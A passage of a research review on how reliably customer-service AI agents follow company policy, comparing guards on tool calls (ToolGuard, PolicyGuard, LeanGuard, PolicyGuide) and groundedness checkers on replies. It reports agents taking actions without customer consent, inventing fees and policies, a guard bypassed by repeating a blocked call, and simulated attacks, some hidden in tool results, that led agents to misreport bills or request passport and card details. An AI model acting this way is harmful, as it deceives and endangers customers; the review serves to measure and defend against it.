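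The 13.8% is a strict measure because missing a single requirement, however minor, fails the whole run. If an agent had a 72% chance of meeting each of five requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all five in only about one run in five. Fixed rules check things like the order of steps, and an LLM judge assesses the wording. Software engineers, rather than lawyers, reviewed how the researchers had turned the regulations into 53 rules, and Yu and colleagues say that a failed run does not establish that anyone broke the law. Still, the gap between 69% and 14% is too wide to attribute to strict marking without checking which requirements the agents missed.

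### Consistency and severity

Companies also need to know whether an agent fails on the same requests each time and how much damage its failures do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrowed measures of this kind from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, including τ-bench, and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

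Princeton's results page, *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, reports how consistently agents succeed or fail at the same task. The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of trials in which the agent succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The most accurate agent succeeded in 83.1% of trials and had a consistency of 0.77. Another succeeded in only 32.1% but scored 0.69, because it mostly failed the same tasks every time.

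An LLM judge checked for breaches of fixed constraints, such as exposing personal data or taking an unauthorised action, and rated the severity of each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, the two most accurate agents had success rates of 58.8% and 58.4% and kept to the constraints in 95% and 94% of cases. But the first agent's breaches had an average severity of 0.79, against 0.54 for the second, a difference that a company comparing only success rates would miss. These averages are based on few examples, since each agent broke the constraints in only about one case in twenty.

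The same page shows how well the agents could tell when they had failed, measured by how often an agent was more confident about a successful attempt than a failed one. Guessing would give 50%, and the thirteen agents listed scored between 44% and 67%. Asking an agent how sure it is would therefore be a poor way to choose which conversations to escalate, at least on these tasks.

### Unsupported claims in written replies

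The τ-bench scores show little about whether replies are grounded, because the tests do not detect a false statement next to the right answer, such as the invented 48-hour cancellation window. The latest version still has this problem. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checks in that version do not establish that the agent met every policy obligation.

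The closest result comes from the launch of the banking test, when Sierra gave the agent the exact documents it needed and the best success rate rose from about 25% to only 40%. Failed searches therefore explain only part of the failures, and agents often misread or misapplied documents they already had. But the 60% failure rate doesn't measure how often agents make unsupported claims, because an agent can describe the dispute policy correctly and then open the dispute incorrectly, or invent a fee and still leave the database in the right state.

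### From the test to live service

None of these figures is the error rate of a live support agent, and a company's own rate could be higher or lower.

*Lost in Simulation* argues that simulated customers are unreliable stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests this by having people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with the same agent and scoring. It compares how people and models communicate, give information, ask for clarification and react to the agent. A simulated customer has the relevant facts in its instructions, while a real one may have lost the order number, misremember the date of purchase or leave halfway through. Some also lie, which would turn near-misses into wrong payments.

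The mix of requests is also artificial. In Kang and colleagues' airline test, nearly half of the customers ask for something they are not allowed to have, and few companies can have that high a share of forbidden requests. The agents were worse at carrying out permitted requests than at refusing forbidden ones, so a larger share of permitted requests would help only if those requests were also simpler than the ones in the test. Many real requests are probably simpler. For example, telling a customer when a parcel will arrive does not require combining 18 documents.

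Finally, some of the answer keys are wrong. Princeton lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answers, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. The best success rate was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 without known problems. The two scores may come from different agents, and the discarded tasks may also have been harder, but much of the apparent error rate seems to have come from flaws in the test. Later versions corrected many such tasks, but *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese test published in October, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that no agent can solve or that have more than one defensible answer. It also reports that τ-bench's way of combining scores overstates how well some models perform.

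## Experiments with checks on refunds, cancellations and other actions

Several research teams have since rerun the simulated tasks from the previous section with a check added before the agent's tool calls. In the most detailed comparison, a checker that reads the conversation raised the share of airline tasks completed in all four trials by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the agent. Almost all of the gain came from stopping forbidden actions. Agents became much better at finishing permitted requests only when the checker followed the entire conversation and guided them from step to step.

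### One cancellation request under three checks

Suppose a customer wants to cancel an economy flight because she is ill. She booked it three days ago and bought travel insurance. The airline policy in τ²-bench allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or insurance covers the customer's reason. The customer also must not have flown any part of the trip. The agent has to find out who she is and why she wants to cancel, list the details and get an explicit "yes". Here the agent proposes the tool call that cancels the reservation after doing everything except asking for the "yes".

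ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues published in 2025, checks the call with ordinary program code. *STAGE* (2026) describes it as a system that compiles policy documents into guard code for tool calls. Each tool gets a chain of small tests, one per rule, and the first test that fails blocks the call with a fixed error message. Kang and colleagues, who ran ToolGuard for comparison with their own checker, found that the tests also look up records. The code can therefore establish that the customer has insurance and hasn't flown yet. In the version they tested it does not receive the conversation, so it cannot establish that she is ill or that nobody asked for her consent. (A later paper by the same team, *PolicyGuide*, describes ToolGuard as able to use the conversation history, so other set-ups may differ.)

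PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' own checker from June 2026, is a language model that reads the whole conversation. It finds that the customer mentioned an illness, that a look-up confirmed the insurance, and that she never agreed to the cancellation. It blocks the cancellation and tells the agent to summarise it and ask for a "yes". Once she agrees, the agent tries again and the checker allows it. The checker is instructed to accept facts only from tool results, so it would block the cancellation if the customer had only claimed to have insurance.

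LeanGuard, the formal system that Sankar and colleagues published in November 2026, applies fixed rules to the call, a fresh copy of the relevant records and a log of earlier events. Its airline rules require, among other things, that the reservation belongs to this customer, that the agent has already looked it up, that there is a valid ground for cancelling, and that the customer confirmed this exact action. A confirmation counts only once and only for the details the customer was shown. The log contains no such confirmation, so the program denies the call and reports which rule failed. In a real service, the customer would confirm on a screen that the agent cannot influence. In the experiments, a separate language model stood in for that screen by reading the conversation.

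### More refusals, but few extra completed requests

Kang and colleagues repeated their test on the 50 airline tasks with each check in place. They used the same model for the agent and for PolicyGuard's checker. The table shows how many tasks an agent passed in all four trials.

| Agent | Check | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Action tasks (of 26) | Overall pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | None | 18 | 5 | 46% |
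| GPT 5.4 | ToolGuard | 21 | 5 | 52% |
| GPT 5.4 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 23 | 13 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ToolGuard | 24 | 5 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PolicyGuard | 24 | 15 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 18 | 6 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ToolGuard | 19 | 3 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PolicyGuard | 24 | 6 | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, every agent passed every refusal task. Together, the three agents passed 13 more of these tasks than they did without a check. On the action tasks, where the customer wants something the policy permits, the agents passed seven they had failed without a check and failed five they had passed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gemini's average success on a single trial stayed at about 70%, but its pass^4 rose because it now succeeded on the same tasks each time.

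ToolGuard improved GPT 5.4's results but worsened those of the other two agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed 13 action tasks on its own but only five with ToolGuard, which blocked 79% of its state-changing calls. Across the three agents, ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of these calls and PolicyGuard blocked 37% to 58%.

PolicyGuard also stopped a larger share of the calls that agents made on refusal tasks than ToolGuard did. It stopped 14 of 14 for GPT 5.4, 3 of 4 for Claude and 18 of 19 for Gemini, while ToolGuard stopped 12 of 15, 2 of 3 and 5 of 16. These rates are based on few cases because the agents usually refused on their own. The 95% confidence interval for PolicyGuard's 3 of 4 with Claude runs from 30% to 95%.

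In both of PolicyGuard's misses, the checker accepted a false statement from the agent. One agent stated that a gift card with a $200 balance covered a $192 fare difference, and another stated that a certain flight existed on the requested date. The airline's simulated booking system rejected both calls, so neither did any damage.

The false alarm rate is harder to work out. On action tasks, PolicyGuard blocked 352 of 784 calls (45%), but many of those blocks were probably right. Kang and colleagues labelled calls by the type of task, so they counted a premature call as correct if the customer's request was permitted. They would count blocking the ill customer's cancellation as a false alarm, even though the agent had not asked for her consent.

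Some blocks were plainly mistaken. With Gemini as checker, PolicyGuard once rejected a customer's clear confirmation of the changes and the payment because the customer had written full sentences instead of the word "yes". Gemini passed that task in all four trials without the checker, but only once with it. In another task, the checker required the agent to formally offer insurance to a customer who had already declined it, and Gemini's successes fell from four to two.

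Part of this strictness came from the checklists. A language model writes them from the policy, and a language model then reviews them in a second pass. The researchers compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand and found that 34 of the policy's 43 requirements appeared exactly, eight appeared partly, and one was missing. The missing requirement bars a change of cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. The checklists also allowed some passengers three free bags instead of four.

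PolicyGuard's prompt includes the full policy and presents the checklist as advice. When the prompt left out the policy and made every checklist item compulsory, the checker blocked 60% of GPT 5.4's calls instead of 44%, and success on a single trial of the action tasks fell from 44% to 29%.

### Why the checker needs the conversation

Kang and colleagues also hid the dialogue from a version of the checker that used the policy without a checklist, but still gave it the agent's tool calls and their results. In 104 runs of the action tasks, it approved no actions, and success on those tasks fell from 26% to zero. The result depends partly on the prompt, which tells the checker to treat any step without evidence as not done. With a more lenient prompt, the checker would have approved some actions, but it could not have distinguished actions the customer had confirmed from the others.

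The paper states this limit as a theorem. Let *A* be the proposed call and *H* everything that came before it, both the dialogue and earlier tool results. *Y* is 1 if the call complies with the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and *p*(*H*, *A*) is the probability that it complies, given both the call and its history. A checker that receives only the call gives it a score *g*(*A*) between 0 and 1. The lowest average squared error that any such checker can reach is

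$$\inf_g \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-g(A))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[p(H,A)(1-p(H,A))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(p(H,A)\mid A)\big]$$

The term with *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty that would remain even with the full history. The variance term is the extra error from leaving the history out, and it is zero only if the same call is equally likely to comply whatever came before it.

For example, suppose an agent makes 100 identical cancellation calls. The customer said "yes" before 80 of them and was never asked before the other 20, and everything else is in order. A checker with the conversation history could judge every call correctly. Without it, the best possible score is 0.8 for every call, which gives an average squared error of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the checker must either pass or block, it has to treat all 100 calls alike, so it will either pass 20 unauthorised cancellations or block 80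 proper ones, however much computing power it uses.

The theorem applies a standard result about variance to a new setting, and it does not show that a checker with the full history will judge well. It also describes a narrower checker than ToolGuard, whose code can fetch records. Of the 43 airline requirements that Kang and colleagues list, 14 depend only on the tool call's details and 10 only on a look-up. The remaining 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, so code cannot settle them without the dialogue.

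A simpler alternative is to have the agent review its own work. The researchers returned each pending call to GPT 5.4 with the same policy and checklist the checker would have received. This raised pass^4 by 4 points, while the separate checker raised it by 12. The same model filled both roles, so the difference did not come from using a stronger model. However, the gap is only four tasks out of 50, and the team tested this with only one agent. A separate checker may also miss some of the same errors as the agent, a problem discussed in a later section.

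A smaller, cheaper checker kept half of the gain. When GPT 5.4-mini checked GPT 5.4, pass^4 was 52%, compared with 58% with the full-size checker and 46% with no checker. The full-size checker added about one cent and 13 seconds to an average conversation, while the smaller one added almost no time.

PolicyGuard made little difference outside the airline tasks. Pass^4 rose from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecom, an increase of one task out of 114 in each case. Only seven of the retail tasks involve a forbidden request, so better refusals could not raise the score much. In telecom, much of the work is talking customers through changes on their own phones, and for that work the agent makes no tool call that PolicyGuard could inspect.

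PolicyGuard worked fairly well against simple deception. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard still refused in all four trials on 21 of the 24 tasks, compared with 18 without it.

### What a formal proof guarantees

LeanGuard replaces the language model's judgement with a rule that has the same outcome every time. If *P*, *R* and *F* are the permissions, requirements and prohibitions that apply to a call, then

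$$\text{allow} \iff \Big(\bigvee_{p\in P} p\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{r\in R} r\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_{f\in F} \neg f\Big) \wedge \text{ErrorFree}$$

The symbols restate the earlier rule that an action needs at least one permission, must meet every requirement and must not fall under any prohibition. ErrorFree means that the program evaluated all of them without an error, which guards against missing data. Suppose a rule forbids cancelling a trip that has already begun, and the departure record is missing. A program without this check might find no evidence of a departure and allow the cancellation, but LeanGuard denies it.

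The rules can also require that an event happened earlier, such as the agent reading this particular reservation, or that a condition has held continuously since some event. The policies for all three τ²-bench domains take 583 lines of code.

The proof that LeanGuard's decisions match the formal policy protects a company only if the records are accurate and every call that matters passes through the program. The proof also doesn't cover how the conversation is interpreted. In the experiments, a language model decided whether the customer had agreed. If it misread a reply, LeanGuard would correctly apply its rules to consent the customer hadn't given. When the researchers audited suspicious runs, they found a few such confirmations, including one that omitted a payment limit the customer had set.

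Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five compact Qwen models. Each model attempted 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks once per set-up. Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 changes to records that violated the formal policy, in 28 of 1,390 runs, but they made none with LeanGuard.

The guarded runs had zero violations by design, because the policy that defines a violation also decides which calls may run. The 33 violations counted in the unguarded runs are an undercount, because the researchers could not check consent in those runs. Missing consent seems to have been common, since 338 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped in the guarded runs were attempts to change something without the customer's confirmation.

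The agent completed fewer tasks with LeanGuard. Success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that its call had not run, a drop that would be unlikely if the guard had no effect (*p* = 0.007). When LeanGuard also explained the denial, success was 70.9%, and chance could account for the remaining loss (*p* = 0.21). Over 1,390 runs, this means roughly 53 fewer completed tasks without explanations and 25 fewer with them, while the guard prevented forbidden changes in at least 28 runs. Whether the guard is worthwhile depends on how much harm the violations would do. About half of the 33 violations broke a rule about the order of steps, which may do no harm if the customer is honest.

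All of the lost tasks were in retail, where success fell by 7.9 points even with explanations. Airline and telecom success rose by about 2.5 points each. A repeat with one model and four runs per task also showed the largest loss in retail, from 86.9% to 75.0%. One likely contributor is a formal rule that allows only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy. This rule accounted for 158 of the stopped calls. Proving that the program follows its rules would not prevent these stops, because the rule itself is too strict. Another 72 stops came from software faults in price handling, unrelated to the policy.

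Two general-purpose guards, ToolSafe and Progent, did not reliably reduce violations of LeanGuard's rules. Forbidden changes occurred in 2.0% of runs without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, and chance could explain both differences from the unguarded rate. The comparison favours LeanGuard because its own policy determined what counted as a violation.

### Explaining a block to the agent

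Sankar and colleagues ran the same rules with and without explanations, which isolates the effect of explaining a denial. Agents repeated the identical call and were blocked again 30% of the time after a denial without an explanation, compared with 22% after a denial with one. The total number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 with explanations.

Agents also recovered more often when a denial came with an explanation, meaning that they met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. They recovered from 48 of 526 explained denials (9.1%), compared with 34 of 620 bare denials (5.5%). The increase is probably real (*p* = 0.02), but recovery remained rare. Some denials are final because the policy forbids the action or the agent has already carried it out. In many others, the agent had tried to use a tool on the customer's phone that only the customer could operate.

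The effect on completed tasks is less certain. Four of the five models did better with explanations, and the average rose by 2 points (*p* = 0.13). The largest model completed fewer tasks with explanations (71.2%) than without them (75.9%). But in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only without explanations, its run with explanations contained no denials, so the explanations can't have caused those failures.

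In the airline experiments, ToolGuard's fixed error messages lengthened conversations on action tasks by four to six turns on average, while PolicyGuard's specific instructions added two to four. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents retrying blindly after uninformative errors. But ToolGuard also blocked more calls, so the wording of the messages may explain only part of the difference.

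A program could also correct the call itself. Sankar and colleagues took 252 denials that arose from wrong details in a call and had Lean search for a nearby call that the policy would allow. It found one, with a proof, in 88 cases, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of these, the corrected call would have sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so the experiment did not test how agents or customers would react to the corrections.

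### A reviewer that created new errors

PolicyGuard and LeanGuard step in only when the agent makes a tool call. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) tested a reviewer that examined nearly every response. If the reviewer found an error, it sent the agent a comment, and the agent tried again, up to five times. GPT-4o, by then an old model, served as both agent and reviewer.

With a plain reviewer prompt, the average success rate on τ²-bench rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. The whole increase came from telecom, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Success fell from 42.0% to 40.7% in airline and from 62.9% to 62.6% in retail. A reviewer prompt written specially for this benchmark did worse, with an average of 52.9%. The average conversation took 2.4 times as long with the reviewer.

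The reviewer also changed the kinds of failure. Policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of failed tasks, while unnecessary talk, where the agent writes to the customer instead of continuing the task, rose from 10% to 27%. Fewer tasks failed with the reviewer, so these shares don't show how often each problem occurred across all tasks. Based on the average failure rates, policy violations fell from about 16% to 8% of all tasks, and unnecessary talk rose from about 5% to 12%. Wrong tool choices stayed at about 10% of all tasks, although their share of failures rose.

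Many of the reviewer's needless objections were that a tool call gave the customer no answer, even though the call had not yet run. In a simpler test of single tool calls, such objections caused redundant rounds of review in 23% of cases. Adding an instruction that a tool call alone can be a complete response reduced this to 8%.

From that simpler test, Ta and colleagues report that their best reviewer had a "helpfulness" of 36.8% and a "harmfulness" of 11.7%, which they summarise as a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1. The paper's abstract defines these as the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer corrects and the share of correct responses that it spoils. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *h* the share of errors corrected and *b* the share of correct responses spoiled, a reviewer improves accuracy only if

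$$h\,e > b\,(1-e)$$

The agent made errors in about 9% of the main test cases. The reviewer would therefore have corrected about 3.3% of all responses and made 10.6% wrong that had been right, lowering accuracy from 91% to about 84%. But the researchers measured a small rise, to 91.8%.

The paper later defines both figures as shares of all test cases. That cannot be right either, because a reviewer can't correct errors in 36.8% of cases when the agent is wrong in only 9%. Perhaps both figures are shares of a smaller group, such as cases where the reviewer asked for a change. Three corrections for every new error would then fit the small improvement. Until the denominator is known, the two percentages can't serve as a catch rate and a false alarm rate.

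Under the abstract's definitions, *h* = 36.8% and *b* = 11.7%, so by the inequality the reviewer would help only an agent that makes errors in more than about 24% of cases, and would make a more accurate agent worse.

### Guiding the whole workflow

PolicyGuide, published in August 2026 by the team behind PolicyGuard, starts earlier in the conversation. Before the system goes into service, a language model turns the company's policy into a graph of steps and branches. After each customer message, a checker locates each of the customer's requests in the graph, finds the first step the agent hasn't completed, and tells the agent what to do next.

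For the ill customer, it would have the agent identify her, open the reservation, ask for her reason, compare it with the insurance, and present a summary. It would authorise the cancellation only after she said "yes", then check that the cancellation had succeeded.

The following results are for GPT 5.4 as agent and checker.

| Domain | No check, pass^4 | PolicyGuard, pass^4 | PolicyGuide, pass^4 |
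|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (114 tasks) | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The differences between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard on airline and retail tasks could be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored 78% on the airline tasks. PolicyGuide did shift GPT 5.4 from refusing toward acting. The model completed nine of the 26 airline action tasks in all four trials instead of five, but passed 22 of the 24 refusal tasks instead of all 24.

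In telecom, the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. By the researchers' count, 54% of the telecom requirements specify an order of steps that depends on earlier results, compared with under 5% in the other two domains. An agent may have to test the phone's connection, tell the customer to change a setting, wait for her answer and test again. Such a task may include no state-changing call by the agent, in which case a check on those calls never runs.

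PolicyGuide needed both the graph and the separate checker. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, GPT 5.4 scored 25.0% without help and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. It scored 32.5% with the graph in its own instructions but no checker, and 35.0% with a checker that guided it from the ordinary policy text instead of the graph. On 40 retail tasks, adding the graph without a checker lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35.0%.

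In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) turned written policies into code and formal checks that run while the agent is still reasoning. When a check fails, the agent gets the reason and continues from that point. Any call that would change a record waits for its check. Average success for a small Qwen model on the telecom tasks rose from 32% to 87%. These tests used the benchmark's solo mode, in which the agent operates the customer's phone itself, so it did not have to explain anything to a customer.

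PolicyGuide also led agents to follow the procedure more often. Two of the researchers wrote separate lists of the required telecom steps, reconciled them, and used the combined list to check 160 runs per system. The agent reached the right result and followed every step in 17.5% of runs without a check, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Even with PolicyGuide, the agent did not follow every step in more than a third of the runs that reached the right result.

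The two papers disagree about PolicyGuard's effect on near-misses, which are actions that look successful even though the agent skipped a required look-up. In the original paper, GPT 5.4's near-miss rate on airline action tasks fell from 33.8% of completed calls to 29.1% with PolicyGuard. In the *PolicyGuide* audit, which counted only successful runs, the rate rose from 25.4% to 32.5% with PolicyGuard and was 15.6% with PolicyGuide. PolicyGuard's effect is therefore uncertain for GPT 5.4, although the original paper found a much larger drop for Claude, from 14.7% to 4.2%.

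PolicyGuide is a weaker barrier than PolicyGuard. It intercepts the first unauthorised state-changing call after each customer message and sends the agent a correction, but it intercepts no more calls until the customer writes again. When the researchers forced the agent to repeat the blocked call immediately, the call went through in all 13 cases. If the checker fails, the system lets the agent continue. A company that used PolicyGuide for refunds would need another control on the payment itself.

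It is also slow and fairly expensive. The checker's fees were 34 to 56 cents per conversation, while PolicyGuard added about one cent. An average retail conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35. *STAGE* instead describes a fixed program that moves through the policy graph itself and calls language models only for limited tasks.

### Harm that involves no action

PolicyGuard does not check what the agent tells the customer, so it would miss a promised refund if the agent never proposes the payment. It would not have stopped any of the false statements about fares, fees and login rules described earlier, because none of them required a state-changing call.

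LeanGuard has the same gap, and some attacks got through it in testing. Sankar and colleagues ran their agents on DTap, a collection of simulated attacks in which someone tries to make an agent break its rules. They allowed the agents to read certain records but not to change any. Attacks made directly through the user's request succeeded 57.9% of the time without a guard and 5.9% with one. The agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because many of those tasks required changing records.

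With LeanGuard in place, 289 attacks still succeeded, including attacks hidden in tool results. The agents did not change any records in these cases, but their replies misreported a bill, misstated a company's policy, or asked customers for passport and card details under a false pretext.

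## Experiments with checks on written replies

A groundedness check can catch false statements that checks on tool calls miss, because it compares a draft reply with the documents and records the agent had when writing it. In a November 2026 test on real support answers, such a checker caught 74% of the answers that human reviewers had faulted, but also flagged 34% of the answers they had accepted. On general benchmarks, current checkers built on the strongest models catch about 77% to 86% of unsupported claims, with false alarm rates of 18% to 27%.

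Models can make these errors even when they have the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 test by the company Vectara in which models summarised a document they were given. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

### From draft to verdict

*An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (Parfenov, 2025) describes a check that Intercom developed for its agent Fin. In the paper's example, a customer has forgotten her password. The agent's draft tells her to click a link on the login page, wait for an SMS with a six-digit code, and enter it, but according to the company's help page, the code comes by email.

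The checker splits the draft into claims and compares each one with the help page. The help page supports the claim about the link and contradicts the claim about the SMS. If the draft had also said that resets are free, and the help page did not mention fees, that claim would be absent from the source.

The agent can correct a claim that its source contradicts, but if the source doesn't contain the information, the agent has to drop the claim, admit that it doesn't know, or escalate. In another of Parfenov's examples, the agent wrote that connecting to a payroll product cost nothing extra, although its sources did not mention a fee. The rewrite dropped the claim and referred the customer to the support team, so it was grounded but no longer answered her question.

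In the password case, the checker returned the sentence about SMS with the reason, and the second draft correctly mentioned email. That draft also added two claims, that the reset email expires and that a missing email might mean the account is closed. Rewrites can introduce new claims, so they need checking too.

Checking a draft in parts helps catch a single wrong detail in a mostly correct text. Hobbs and Hinson tested this on news summaries, 57 of which contained something unsupported. A model that read each summary as a whole caught 21 of the 57, while their system, which combines several models and also checks parts separately, caught 33.

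A sentence can be hard to judge by itself, so OpenAI's guide recommends assessing both each sentence and the whole reply. *HalluDetect* (2025), a study of a legal-help chatbot, describes a checker that wrongly flagged a name and email address in a draft notice because it had not taken the conversation into account. A checker therefore needs the conversation, but it should not treat everything in it as proof. For example, it can accept the name a customer gives for a letter, but a customer's claim to Gold status should be checked against a record.

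### Four ways to make the comparison

Text similarity takes the least computation, but it would probably pass the SMS sentence because nearly all of its words also appear on the help page. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter check that extracts values from a reply, searches the source for exact or approximate matches, and tests whether the arithmetic adds up. This suits prices and dates, but it can reject a correct reply that uses "two weeks" where the source has "14 days". In Hobbs and Hinson's system, a rule that compared numbers stopped 29 unsupported claims, but also 107 supported ones.

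Small classifiers learn from replies in which people have marked the unsupported passages. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested one with 396 million parameters on 2,700 labelled replies from RAGTruth, a public collection. The classifier took 81 milliseconds per reply on a data-centre graphics processor. Given two random replies, one with unsupported passages and one without, it rated the one with unsupported passages as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

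The same researchers built a second kind of classifier. A separate language model with 3 to 14 billion parameters reads the source and the reply without writing anything, and a simple formula turns its internal activations into a risk score. The classifier took 60 to 198 milliseconds and ranked the pair correctly 88% to 89% of the time. Averaging the scores of the two classifiers raised this to 92%.

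These results may not carry over to customer support. About 35% of the test replies contained an error. For two models whose replies were wrong only about 10% of the time, the activation-based classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.76 to 0.40. A checker would score 0.40 if, for example, it caught 60% of the bad replies and 70% of its flags were false alarms. The classifier's training data contained no dialogue, and on dialogues from another collection it ranked pairs correctly only 68% to 80% of the time.

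An LLM judge needs no labelled training examples and can explain its verdict. The agent can use the explanation to rewrite its reply, but generating it takes time and money. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a choice from a fixed list with a probability and write no text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) calculates that one of these, Jev, costs about $0.05 per 1,000 claims, compared with $8.93 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, even when Astra answers with only a label.

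Repeated sampling checks a reply without comparing it with the source. The system generates several answers to the same question and measures how much they disagree. If three drafts mention email and two mention SMS, the uncertainty is high. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that this costs five to ten times as much as generating one answer and adds a delay of seconds. If the agent misreads the help page the same way every time, the drafts agree and the check misses the error.

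Vendors also sell ready-made uncertainty scores. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* illustrates one with an invented shop that withholds any reply scoring below 0.7. The shop's policy excludes earrings from free returns, and the agent drafted a reply saying this exclusion also covered nose rings. The reply scored 0.58, so the customer got an apology and a transfer instead. A harmless reply saying the agent could not provide a phone number scored 0.45 and was also withheld. NVIDIA gives three such examples and no error rates.

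### Intercom's generate-and-critique experiment

Intercom's check is a loop between two prompts, one that writes the reply and one that criticises it. The critic is instructed to compare the draft with the sources line by line and rate the severity of each problem. "Low" covers very minor extrapolations and extremely reasonable assumptions, and "high" covers any statement the sources do not support. If a draft fails, the system adds the faulty sentences and the reasons to the next writing prompt as mistakes to avoid. If no draft passes within three rounds, the system escalates.

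Parfenov ran this loop on 148 questions that had led to hallucinations. Help articles alone could answer all of them, provided the company had written the right article.

| Outcome | Share | Approximate number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The loop removed the hallucination | 75% | 111 |
| The system escalated the question | 19% | 28 |
| The rewrite kept the error and passed | 6% | 9 |

Most of the escalated questions had no answer in the available articles, so a person would have had to handle them anyway. In the 6% of cases, the agent reworded the sentence without correcting it, and the critic accepted the new wording.

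Drafts passed after one round in 81% of cases and after two in another 7.3%, and every case that went to a third round ended in escalation. So about 88% passed, which doesn't quite fit with 19% being escalated. Perhaps some drafts passed by stating that the information was missing, and a person then took over.

The experiment cannot measure the false alarm rate because the set contained no correct replies. A critic that rejected every draft would have escalated all 148 questions and let no error through, but it would be useless in practice.

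The set also favours the critic. Some examples came from customer feedback, but Intercom found others by running the critic on past replies ("farming"), so it already knew the critic could detect those errors. The set excludes errors that neither a customer nor the critic had noticed. Parfenov does not say what share of the examples came from each source.

The experiment also did not compare the critic with simply asking the agent again. Language models' replies vary between attempts, so some of the 111 hallucinations might have disappeared without criticism. The experiment does show that a critic can turn many known errors into acceptable replies, usually in one round, but the 75% is not an estimate of how many errors the loop would remove in live service.

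### Tests on customer-service answers

The most informative test on support text comes from Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They work at T-Tech on an agent that answers questions about a bank's referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. Their judge, GPT-5.5, received the conversation, the business rules, the agent's tool results and the finished answer. Three to five human reviewers had assessed each of 1,025 answers. The paper reports that the judge's precision was 0.83 and its recall 0.74, and that its verdicts differed from the reviewers' on 291 answers. From these figures, one can calculate how many verdicts of each kind were right and wrong.

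| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer found an error | 523 | 184 |
| No reviewer found an error | 107 | 211 |

The catch rate is therefore 74% and the false alarm rate 34%, but the human labels were not fully reliable. When the researchers reread the 291 disagreements, they found that the reviewers' software had garbled currency symbols, and that 70 of the apparent misses were reviewers' complaints about those symbols. In 40 of the apparent false alarms, the judge had correctly flagged that required information was missing, which the reviewers had overlooked.

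Correcting these 110 labels raises the catch rate to 83% and lowers the false alarm rate to 19%. In the remaining 67 false alarms, the judge flagged additions that the sources did not support but that were harmless by the reviewers' standards. The judge also missed 103 substantive errors. The corrected rates may look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers do not report rechecking the 211 answers that both the judge and the reviewers had passed.

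T-Tech used this judge to evaluate finished answers. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.5 checked its own draft for unsupported claims and broken rules before giving a final answer. Over three runs on 500 conversations, the share of text answers that the judge flagged fell by about a tenth, from 17.5% to 15.8%. The share of responses that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 86.0% to 82.9%. Intercom's test could not have shown this small trade-off between accuracy and helpfulness.

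Better search results barely changed the share of flagged answers, which fell only from 17.5% to 17.1% when the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the entire knowledge base. Training had a much larger effect. After they trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to write answers supported by the evidence it had retrieved, its share of flagged answers fell from 68.6% to 8.6%. However, the share of its responses that addressed the customer's need also fell, from 89.0% to 71.5%.

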